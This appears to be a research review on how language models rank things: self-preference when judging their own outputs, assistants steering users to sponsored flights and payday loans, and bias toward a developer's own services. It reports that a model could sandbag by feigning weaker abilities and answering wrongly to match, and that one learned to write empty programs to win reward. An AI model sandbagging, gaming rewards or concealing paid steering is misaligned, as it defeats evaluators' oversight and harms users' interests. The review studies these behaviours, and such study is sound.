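| Extra inflation of A's score | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance that B is better when A scores higher | Average quality lost by adopting the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 9% | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 16% | 0.005 |
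| 0.20 | 18.0% | 26% | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 25.5% | 34% | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 43% | 0.083 |

Small differences in inflation do the user little harm because A can overtake B only when the two are nearly equal. But the benefit to A's maker can be large, especially in a long list. If there are ten tools and the model adds 0.1 more to one of them, that tool's chance of coming first doubles from 10% to 20%. In half of the cases where it comes first, another tool is better. The user loses only about 0.005 in quality on average, so users might never notice a bias that doubled one company's sales.

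Random exaggeration also causes ranking errors, without favouring either tool. If each tool's score independently had a 50% chance of being inflated by 0.12, only one score would be inflated in half of all pairs. The reader would misorder 11.3% of those pairs, or 5.6% of all pairs.

A user who knows that the model adds 0.1 more to A can subtract the difference and recover the right order every time. But the adviser with a known favourite and the same gap in bias misorders 22% of pairs in equilibrium, because that adviser anticipates the user's correction. Users can easily correct the models' exaggeration only as long as the models don't adjust their reports in response.

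For the same reason, asking a model for a ranking may be safer than asking for scores and sorting them. If the model exaggerates every score by the same amount, sorting them still gives the right order, but a model that learned to exaggerate strategically would make its scores less informative. Even then, by Theorem 1, a model with the same bias towards every tool would have no reason to misreport the order.

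Whether models behave this way is unknown. A targeted literature search found no experiment that gives language models a ranking version of the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues showed the models one quality at a time, with a bias that didn't depend on the item. The models' exaggeration followed the bias stated in the prompt, so a model with a bias of 0.12 on A and 0.02 on B might well add those amounts to its scores, which would produce the 9.5% error rate. An experiment could test this by showing a model both qualities and asking for scores in one condition and only the order in another.

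### Claims about the model's own abilities

A user may also ask a model what it can do. Unlike pure cheap talk, the answer can be checked against the model's performance, but only in one direction. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves this for claims about whether a model can tell two inputs apart.

Take two versions of a program, one safe and one with a subtle flaw. Suppose a model claims that it can distinguish them when in fact they look identical to it. It must then give the same verdict on both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. An evaluator who knows the difference can refute the claim by testing both versions. (A model that guesses at random might pass once, but it is unlikely to pass repeatedly.)

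Now suppose the model can tell the versions apart but claims that it can't. If it always gives both the same verdict, no test of its behaviour can refute the claim, because a weaker model that couldn't tell them apart would give the same answers.

Tests are a good defence against a model that has an incentive to seem better than it is, such as an adviser competing for users, but they don't work if the model benefits from seeming weaker, for instance because evaluators would restrict a more capable one.

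The same problem can affect a model's ranking of its own abilities, though Mahran's theorem doesn't cover rankings. A model that is better at law than at medicine can claim the reverse, then answer enough legal questions wrongly to make its test results match. An author in the Isotonic Mechanism can't change the reviewers' scores to fit a false ranking.

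## Language models ranking their own outputs

A language model that ranks several answers may have written all of them or only one. A coding assistant that writes sixteen versions of a program and submits the one it rates highest has no more reason to favour one draft than another. But a model that judges a contest it has entered may favour its own answer. Researchers use the term self-preference for a model's tendency to rate its own outputs more highly than their quality warrants, as judged by others.

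Drafts by one model on one question fit the conditions of Theorem 1 well. They look alike in advance, and any incentive to overstate quality applies equally to all of them, so the model has no reason to misreport their order. But the theorem assumes that the sender knows which item is better, and a model may not be able to identify which of its drafts is right.

### Picking the best of several drafts

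Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, compared two ways for a model to choose among its own drafts. In one, the model scores each draft separately from 1 to 10 and picks the highest. In the other, it sees two drafts together and gives each a score from 1 to 10. A draft's final score is then its share of wins, with clear wins counting for more:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

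Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if draft $i$ wins, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if it loses. The small number $\tau$ gives ties some weight. A 9–2 win can count seven times as much as a 6–5 win.

Sixteen drafts make 120 pairs, and comparing them all takes a lot of compute. The method instead mostly pairs drafts that have done about equally well so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament. With 48 comparisons, this raised accuracy on one set of coding problems to 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for random pairs.

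Language models chose better among their own drafts by comparing them than by scoring each one separately. On competition programming problems, comparison raised the share of correct submissions from 66.1% to 73.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight fixes for each of 300 real software issues. Its first fix worked 26.3% of the time. Choosing by separate scores raised this to 28.3%, and comparing pairs raised it to 33.3%, although the model could not run any of the code.

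The comparisons used more computation than the separate scores, but that doesn't explain the gain. When each method used 64 model calls, including those that wrote the drafts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on coding problems with comparisons and 33% with separate scores.

The separate scores often failed because they clustered near the maximum. On one problem, the model gave 12 of its 16 drafts a perfect 10, although only four were correct. On another, the only correct draft got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10, but the correct draft won its head-to-head comparisons. Singh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

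Models can also apply an unstable standard when they score items one at a time. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) had models rate the coherence of news summaries on five-point scales that differed only in their numbers. Qwen2.5-14B's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, but only 0.31 on a scale from 2 to 6. The study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier.

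These results resemble the game-theoretic one, but the cause is different. The models had nothing to gain by exaggerating, and their separate scores failed because they were poor measurements. The experiments show that comparisons can be more accurate than separate scores, but not whether a model would still compare its outputs honestly if it had something to gain.

### How likely the answer is to be right

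When a model ranks sixteen of its own drafts, one comes first even if all of them are wrong. To decide whether to use that draft, a user needs an absolute claim about how likely it is to be right.

The confidence levels that models state for their answers are often too coarse to be useful. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, for half of its answers across 12 datasets. They instead showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They made several such comparisons per question, then used a rating system like the one used in chess to turn the choices into a score for each answer.

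They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each method, they calculated the model's accuracy on the answers it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On average, this figure was 3.5 percentage points higher when the models made comparisons than when they were asked directly for a number between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, from 76.2% to 82.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 1.1 points.

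Part of that gain came from asking more often. When the researchers instead asked for a number up to 15 times and combined the results, the advantage of comparisons fell to 1.7 points. For Llama, the repeated ratings did better than comparisons on all three sets of commonsense questions.

This test measures only whether a model puts its answers in the right order. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1, so a score of 1 doesn't indicate how likely an answer is to be right. A user can check the lowest-ranked answers first, but has to check a sample to learn how many answers in the batch are wrong.

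Repeating a yes-or-no check is another way to get a finer absolute score. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), the model checks each draft many times, and the draft that passes most often wins. The model compares drafts directly only if the three best score within 5% of each other and disagree on the final answer. Repetition averages out random mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

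Training can improve selection while making the scores less useful as probabilities. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write programs and to compare them. It then reached 53.9% on one set of coding problems, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to score programs separately. Their reward treats a correct program as a 1 and a wrong one as a 0, and gives credit only for scores within 0.2 of the correct value. They found that without this threshold, the model learned to give every program a safe middling score. But the threshold also trains the model to overstate its confidence. If it is 60% sure a program is correct, a score of 0.6 gets no reward, while a score of 1 gets the full reward 60% of the time.

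### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a model ranks its own answer first when comparing it with other models' answers. This measure can make a good model look biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but seven other models also ranked its answers highly, at about second out of eight.

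Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For the answer by model $j$, let $r_{kj}$ be the rank it gets from judge $k$. Its rank bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

A positive number means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other seven judges did. A strong answer doesn't produce a positive number by itself, because its quality affects both terms.

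The rank bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured themselves. The average ranks in the table follow from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report. The last column compares scores on a scale from 0 to 5 instead of ranks.

| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Rank bias in places | Its own score minus the others' |
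|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Counting only wins would make the two Qwen models look unbiased, since they usually ranked their own answers near the bottom. But they still ranked those answers slightly higher than the other judges did. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could not have moved them up by much more than one place. Its bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so Opus isn't necessarily a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

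Scores and ranks can suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. The most likely reason is that Terra judges every answer strictly. Like a bias shared by all the answers, that strictness doesn't affect their order, so a ranking can reveal favouritism that the scores would hide.

The rank measure slightly exaggerates the effect, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If the judges would otherwise agree and each moves its own answer up by $d$ places, the other answers fall by $d/7$ on average, and the measured gap is $8d/7$. A gap of 1.22 then means a typical judge moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

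The judges had also scored the answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Without those criteria, the bias on a sample of 100 questions was about the same, at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged conversations with a simulated patient.

The main weakness is that the standard of comparison is a panel of other models. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so a model that ranks its own answer higher than the panel does may sometimes be right.

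*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in image captions. Twelve models described 4,500 images, then gave about 1.3 million scores to the captions, including their own. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all twelve favoured their own. Some also favoured captions by related models. The adjustment rescales the scores for each model's captions to the same spread, so the results show how far a self-score stands out but not how many points the preference adds.

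### Favouring itself or judging badly

A model that misunderstands a question may write a wrong answer and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding. It may also find the question too hard to judge and choose at random. In both cases it will sometimes prefer its own bad answer, even though who wrote the answer has no effect on its choice.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this. They take questions on which an answer key or a panel of other models judged the model's answer worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the model is to vote for its own answer. Then they replace its answer with a third model's answer that also lost to the rival's, and measure how likely the model is to vote for that one. They define self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities.

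Suppose a model can't solve a problem and votes by coin toss. It will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and it will also choose the third model's wrong answer half the time. The difference between the two rates is zero, although the first rate alone would look like a large bias.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the methods of four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average it explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

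Some language models voted for their own wrong answers much more often than for other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65% and 23 points. On a mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33% of the time, but for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Larger models tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones.

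A model might still favour its own wrong answer over a different wrong answer because it believes its own is correct. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only replacements that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though noisier. The model's belief in its final answer therefore doesn't seem to explain the remaining preference, but the model may still find its own reasoning easier to believe.

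The control also changes how to interpret an influential finding. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognizing their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more. This correlation suggested that self-recognition might cause self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own summaries 47% to 50% of the time when those summaries were worse. But they chose other models' worse summaries even more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points. Each test used between 59 and 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

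These results don't directly contradict the medical study. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, and only on answers that had lost. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on every answer, but their measure counts honest misjudgement as self-preference. Applying the control to the medical answers would require a reliable way to tell which were worse, which the physicians' reviews might eventually provide.

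### The effect of being told "this is yours"

Most of these studies can't separate a model's identity from its writing style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having ten models choose story elements, such as an event or a setting, from the same list of 200. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

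Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, the largest gap, but most of the other judges liked its selections too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges but let its size vary between them.

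The researchers showed each judge selections of similar quality and labelled each one, truly or falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other, whoever had made it, and the real author made no measurable difference. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, than they gave without labels.

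A smaller experiment with research proposals gave a similar but less tidy result. The "own" label raised a proposal's overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1, so the label doesn't simply raise all scores.

In the medical study, however, showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because a model's name works as an "own" label only if the judge connects the name with itself.

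Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a model may not connect its own name with itself. They asked models to pair positive and negative words with their own names and those of competitors. On its public website, GPT-4o strongly favoured "GPT". The preference disappeared when they used the API, which has no built-in message telling the model what it is. When asked which version of Claude they were, some models in that setting said they were Claude 2.0.

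GPT-4o gave "GPT" the good words and "Gemini" the bad ones 94% of the time when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, but only 0.2% of the time when they told it that it was Gemini. Models even favoured an invented competitor called Kingo when told that they were Kingo.

The assigned identity also affected more practical judgements, though by less. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who had praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who had praised Gemini. The researchers ran 24 such comparisons, including some about security software and medical chatbots, and the results significantly favoured the assigned identity in 20.

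Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral hardly changed the results. But a model could play the role well and follow the request for neutrality badly. No model in the experiments was asked to rank its own outputs. The experiments show that identity can shift a model's judgement, but that effect can explain a model's preference for its own answer in a blind ranking only if the model somehow recognizes the answer as its own.

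### Which explanations fit a biased sender

Models may prefer their own outputs in blind rankings because they give higher ratings to text they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own. Wataoka and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2024. It would also explain why models sometimes favour the outputs of closely related models, which often have similar training.

Chae and colleagues count their blind experiment as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Each model had a recognizable pattern of choices, since a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the models didn't favour their own patterns. The experiment used the same prewritten sentences for every model, though, which removed the familiar wording that might cause the effect, so it is weak evidence about judges that read ordinary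 answers.

A language model ranking its own outputs can be misled by familiar wording or by its own earlier mistake. The game-theoretic model of a biased sender doesn't fit these cases, because that sender misreports what it knows, while the language model may be reporting its actual estimate.

The label effect looks more like a sender with a favourite, because the judge's score for the same selection changes with who is credited. But the models gained nothing from a high score. They may only have learned to associate "your own" with "good", as Lehr and colleagues suggest.

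A model that favors its own answers would fit the game best if training gave it an incentive to do so. If a developer rewards a model whenever a judge picks its answer, and the model is sometimes the judge, training could teach it to rank its own answer first even when it has enough information to know that another is better. None of these self-preference studies varied what the model gained by winning, so they can't show whether this happens.

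Singh and colleagues found that a reward distorted the work of a model that wrote and judged programs, but didn't lead the model to praise itself. When training included pairs in which both programs were wrong, the model could start writing empty programs, because it could earn a reward for correctly marking them as wrong. They prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

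An experiment could distinguish strategic bias from mistaken judgement by telling the judge that the user will move the judge's own answer down one place. If familiarity causes the bias, the ranking should stay about the same, whereas a strategic judge would rank its own answer higher to offset the correction. Researchers could also compare the judge's rankings of the same answers before and after training that rewards it for winning.

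For now, a benchmark can avoid the most direct problem by ignoring each model's ranking of its own answer. Ansari and colleagues also recommend using judges from several model families. This should work reasonably well if the bias comes from familiarity. It would be less reliable against a strategic judge, which could still help itself, most of all by ranking the best rival answer low. That incentive would give it the submodular preferences for which comparisons lose their credibility.

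## AI assistants ranking products, tools and vendors

A company that runs a shopping or travel assistant may earn more when users choose certain products. If every seller paid the company the same amount, the bias would be equal across products, and the user would have some reason to believe the assistant's ranking. If only some sellers pay, the assistant is biased toward their products, and the user may not know which ones they are. Several experiments from 2026 measure what language models recommend when only some sellers pay, and others test whether models favour certain products when nobody pays.

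### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven situations in which a user's interests conflict with the income of the company running the assistant. For example, the assistant might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, leave out its flaws, or send the user to a paid service for a task the assistant could do itself. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

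Most of the tests used an imaginary flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, included a request to favour a few sponsoring airlines but left the final decision to the model. A user asked for help choosing a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one from another airline for $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's existing bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

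Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, users whose circumstances suggested a high income got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98% of the time, although it had recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models in the first experiment.

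These users could discount the recommendations if they knew which airlines were paying, but most replies don't disclose this. Disclosure is less likely to backfire here than with a strategic adviser, because a model following a fixed prompt doesn't adjust its advice to how much users discount it, though the operator could learn this and rewrite the prompt. Operators also have a legal reason to disclose. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that it depends on payments.

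The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were just following instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. Both points are reasonable. The experiment shows that an operator could easily make a chatbot steer its users, not that any chatbot on the market does. But models given the same suggestion recommended the sponsored flight at very different rates, so obedience isn't the whole explanation. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

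### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials when GPT-4o classified the replies, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. When the smaller GPT-4o mini classified the same replies, the overall rate was 71%.

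Maier and colleagues also report that a regression on GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices gave nearly the same intercept as the original study, 0.81 compared with 0.86. This may be a coincidence, because Wu and colleagues' intercepts all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, whereas 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 0.69.

That regression used trials in which the prompt stated the site's commission and the user's wealth. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly responded to the commission, whereas a human seller would probably push the sponsored flight harder for a larger one. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 5 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the general suggestion to favour sponsors unless the user clearly couldn't afford the ticket,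 rather than trying to maximize the company's income.

Maier and colleagues then tested four sentences that a user could add to the request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
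| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt requesting a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which accounts for most of the effect. In the open models, this prompt reduced sponsored recommendations by 45.9 points, and the instruction without the table reduced them by 44.5. Telling the model to disregard the sponsorship worked almost as well, without any mention of a table or price. The models therefore didn't need to make an explicit comparison to recommend the sponsored flight less often.

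The table may still have helped GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials when told to pick the cheapest, and in none when also asked for a table. But the table wasn't the only difference between the prompts, since only the one without it told the model not to discuss sponsorship. Nobody tested a request for a table alone, so we don't know whether that would be enough to prevent sponsored recommendations. An experiment could test this by asking for a table and then a recommendation, without saying how to choose.

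A comparison removes a bias that is the same for every item, but here the operator wants the model to favour one flight over the other, so the theory gives no reason to expect that comparing them would be enough. A table could still make the advice easier to check. Prices are verifiable, and the models didn't misstate them, but when Wu and colleagues' models brought up a sponsored flight, they concealed the price comparison 21% of the time on average. With a table, the user can see that the recommended flight costs twice as much. Maier and colleagues counted only the final recommendation, so their results don't measure this benefit.

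Asking for the cheapest option doesn't always work either. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes a preprint by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, who ran 325,000 tests on shopping agents built from 13 models with access to fictional users' financial and personal details. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy users than to poor ones, although the report mentions no sponsor. When users asked for the most affordable flight, the gap fell to about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from $177 to $208.

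### When every sponsored option is bad

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, to a user in serious financial trouble. In the system prompt, they told the models to promote the lenders only when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them. Every other model in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

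In Maier and colleagues' replication, the ten open models promoted payday loans in 95.8% of trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. These rates may be too high because a program counted every reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that counting warnings inflated the rates by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

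A ranking can omit the outside option of choosing nothing on the list. An assistant could rank three payday lenders accurately, and the user might still be better off borrowing from none of them. Asking for a table of lenders wouldn't solve this, since the cheapest acceptable choice would still be a payday loan. The user would have to ask whether to borrow at all, and what else they could do.

Maier and colleagues treat harmful products as an exception to their remedy, because people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers. They tested the four added sentences only on flights, though, so a simple request to ignore sponsors might also work for loans. But a desperate user is less likely to think of asking, and Claude's results show that a model can withhold the recommendation without being asked.

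### What companies promise about paid placement

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads for US users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month versions. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the company promised to label the ads, separate them from the answers and keep them away from sensitive topics. The tests began in February, with the ads below the answers. OpenAI says it generates the answers independently of the advertising, according to *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026).

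If OpenAI keeps that promise, users can see that a company paid for an ad and can discount it without distrusting the answer above it. Wu and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which the sponsorship influences the answer itself.

View from the Wing quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, it would be "probably catastrophic" for its relationship with users. He found it more acceptable for ChatGPT to recommend its best guess and take the same cut of the booking as it would from any other hotel.

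An equal fee for every hotel would come close to the equal bias that makes rankings credible. An equal percentage would give the company a reason to favour expensive rooms, since at 10% it earns $30 on a $300 room and only $15 on a $150 room. Even with a fixed fee, the company would earn nothing if the user stayed with a friend, so it would still be biased against that outside option.

Separating ads from answers on the screen may not keep the ads from influencing the answers if the model reads them. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that Mount Sinai researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on medical cases, some with a clearly labelled drug ad placed just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. Their responses mentioned the ad as part of the reasoning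 only 30% of the time.

The ads mostly changed choices between suitable treatments. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that ads for inferior drugs or drugs without good evidence generally didn't sway the models, and that Anthropic's models changed their choices much less than Google's. As with any small difference in bias, a patient may lose little while the manufacturer gains many sales. The result doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise, since an ad can't affect the answer this way if the model never sees it.

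Users may not notice that an AI assistant is favouring a product. In The Media Online's *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), computer scientists describe a study in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One gave ordinary replies, another included undisclosed ads, and the third labelled its sponsored suggestions. For example, a chatbot asked for a diet and exercise plan might suggest a particular calorie-tracking app. The ads influenced people's product choices, and most participants didn't recognize the manipulation, so they couldn't discount the recommendations as the rational receiver in the theory would.

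### The developer's own services

A developer that also sells cloud services can profit from its model's recommendations without a sponsor. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that write software tend to choose their own developer's services. It used 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several companies offer comparable services.

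A Google model might choose Google's service simply because it is popular. Catal and colleagues therefore compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba with three models from companies whose services weren't in the test. They define the bias as the difference in how often the two groups choose a given company's services. For example, if the comparison models chose Google's services 40% of the time and a Google model chose them 50% of the time, the bias would be 10 percentage points. (For OpenAI's models, the affiliated services include those of Microsoft, its close partner.)

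Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference for their own company's services when writing individual pieces of code. The preference was usually much larger when they built ten-file projects as agents.

| Model | Bias in single pieces of code | Bias when building a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
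| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias. In agent projects, it cut Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

The user might guess that a Google model favours Google's services, so this is close to the case where the adviser's bias is known. But in a ten-file project, the user may never see a recommendation that they could discount. They have in effect delegated the choice to the model, which works well only if the model values the options as they do. An early choice can also affect later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's share of the services in later, unrelated files was about 90%. Some of that persistence may be sensible, since keeping everything with one provider can simplify a project.

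Catal and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence of intent. A company's models may favour its services because they were trained on more of its documentation, for instance. The user gets the same code either way, but the cause affects what happens when users correct for the bias. A bias from training data wouldn't grow in response, whereas a company that wanted to sell its services could train its next model to favour them more.

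The study didn't include Claude models, and tests for other kinds of bias towards a model's own company give mixed results. Lehr and colleagues found that models also associate positive words with their own companies and chief executives. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post about artificial general intelligence and estimated the chance that language models would achieve it by 2035. Some Claude models gave higher estimates when the post was tagged with Anthropic's name than with a competitor's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini gave lower estimates when the tag was Google's.

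*Structured but Fragile* (2026) had four models score plans for defending computer systems and found no preference for plans labelled with the judge's own name. The label changed a plan's score by 0.0 on average over 108 comparisons. None of these studies has an assistant rank AI models for a user who is about to buy one, so they don't show whether ChatGPT, for example, would recommend OpenAI's products over better ones from a competitor.

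### Preferences that nobody paid for

Models may also favour whole categories of products or careers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of five investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. At least one AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists. In those lists, the highest-ranked AI option had an average position of 1.23, so it usually came first. These results aren't evidence of bias by themselves, because there is no agreement on how often a good adviser should recommend AI.

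Salaries are a better test because estimates can be checked against official records. Trabelsi and colleagues matched AI jobs with other jobs on characteristics including occupation, state, industry and level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the other salaries by 3.5%.

For a user choosing a career, the gap between the two errors matters more than their size, because exaggerating both salaries equally would leave the jobs in the right order. With the average errors, a non-AI job has to pay about 7% more than an AI job before the model gives it the higher estimate. An adviser with a favourite creates the same kind of margin, but this one is hidden because the user has no particular reason to suspect that a salary estimate favours AI.

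Part of the model's preference comes from the job title alone. When Trabelsi and colleagues replaced a non-AI title with the matched AI title and changed nothing else, the predicted salary rose by about 10%. In the official records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes, so a general bias toward technology doesn't fully explain the results.

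Brands can have a similar advantage. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that in at least half the topics tested, three assistants each put their preferred name in the top five more than 80% of the time. In telecommunications, two favoured Verizon and the third favoured T-Mobile. This shows a stable preference but not necessarily a mistake, since a well-known company may deserve to appear on most such lists.

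Chu and Hou controlled for quality by giving three models ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This choice isn't necessarily unreasonable, because a name can be useful evidence when nothing else differs. A user loses nothing by getting one of ten identical products, but the other nine sellers get no sales from these recommendations.

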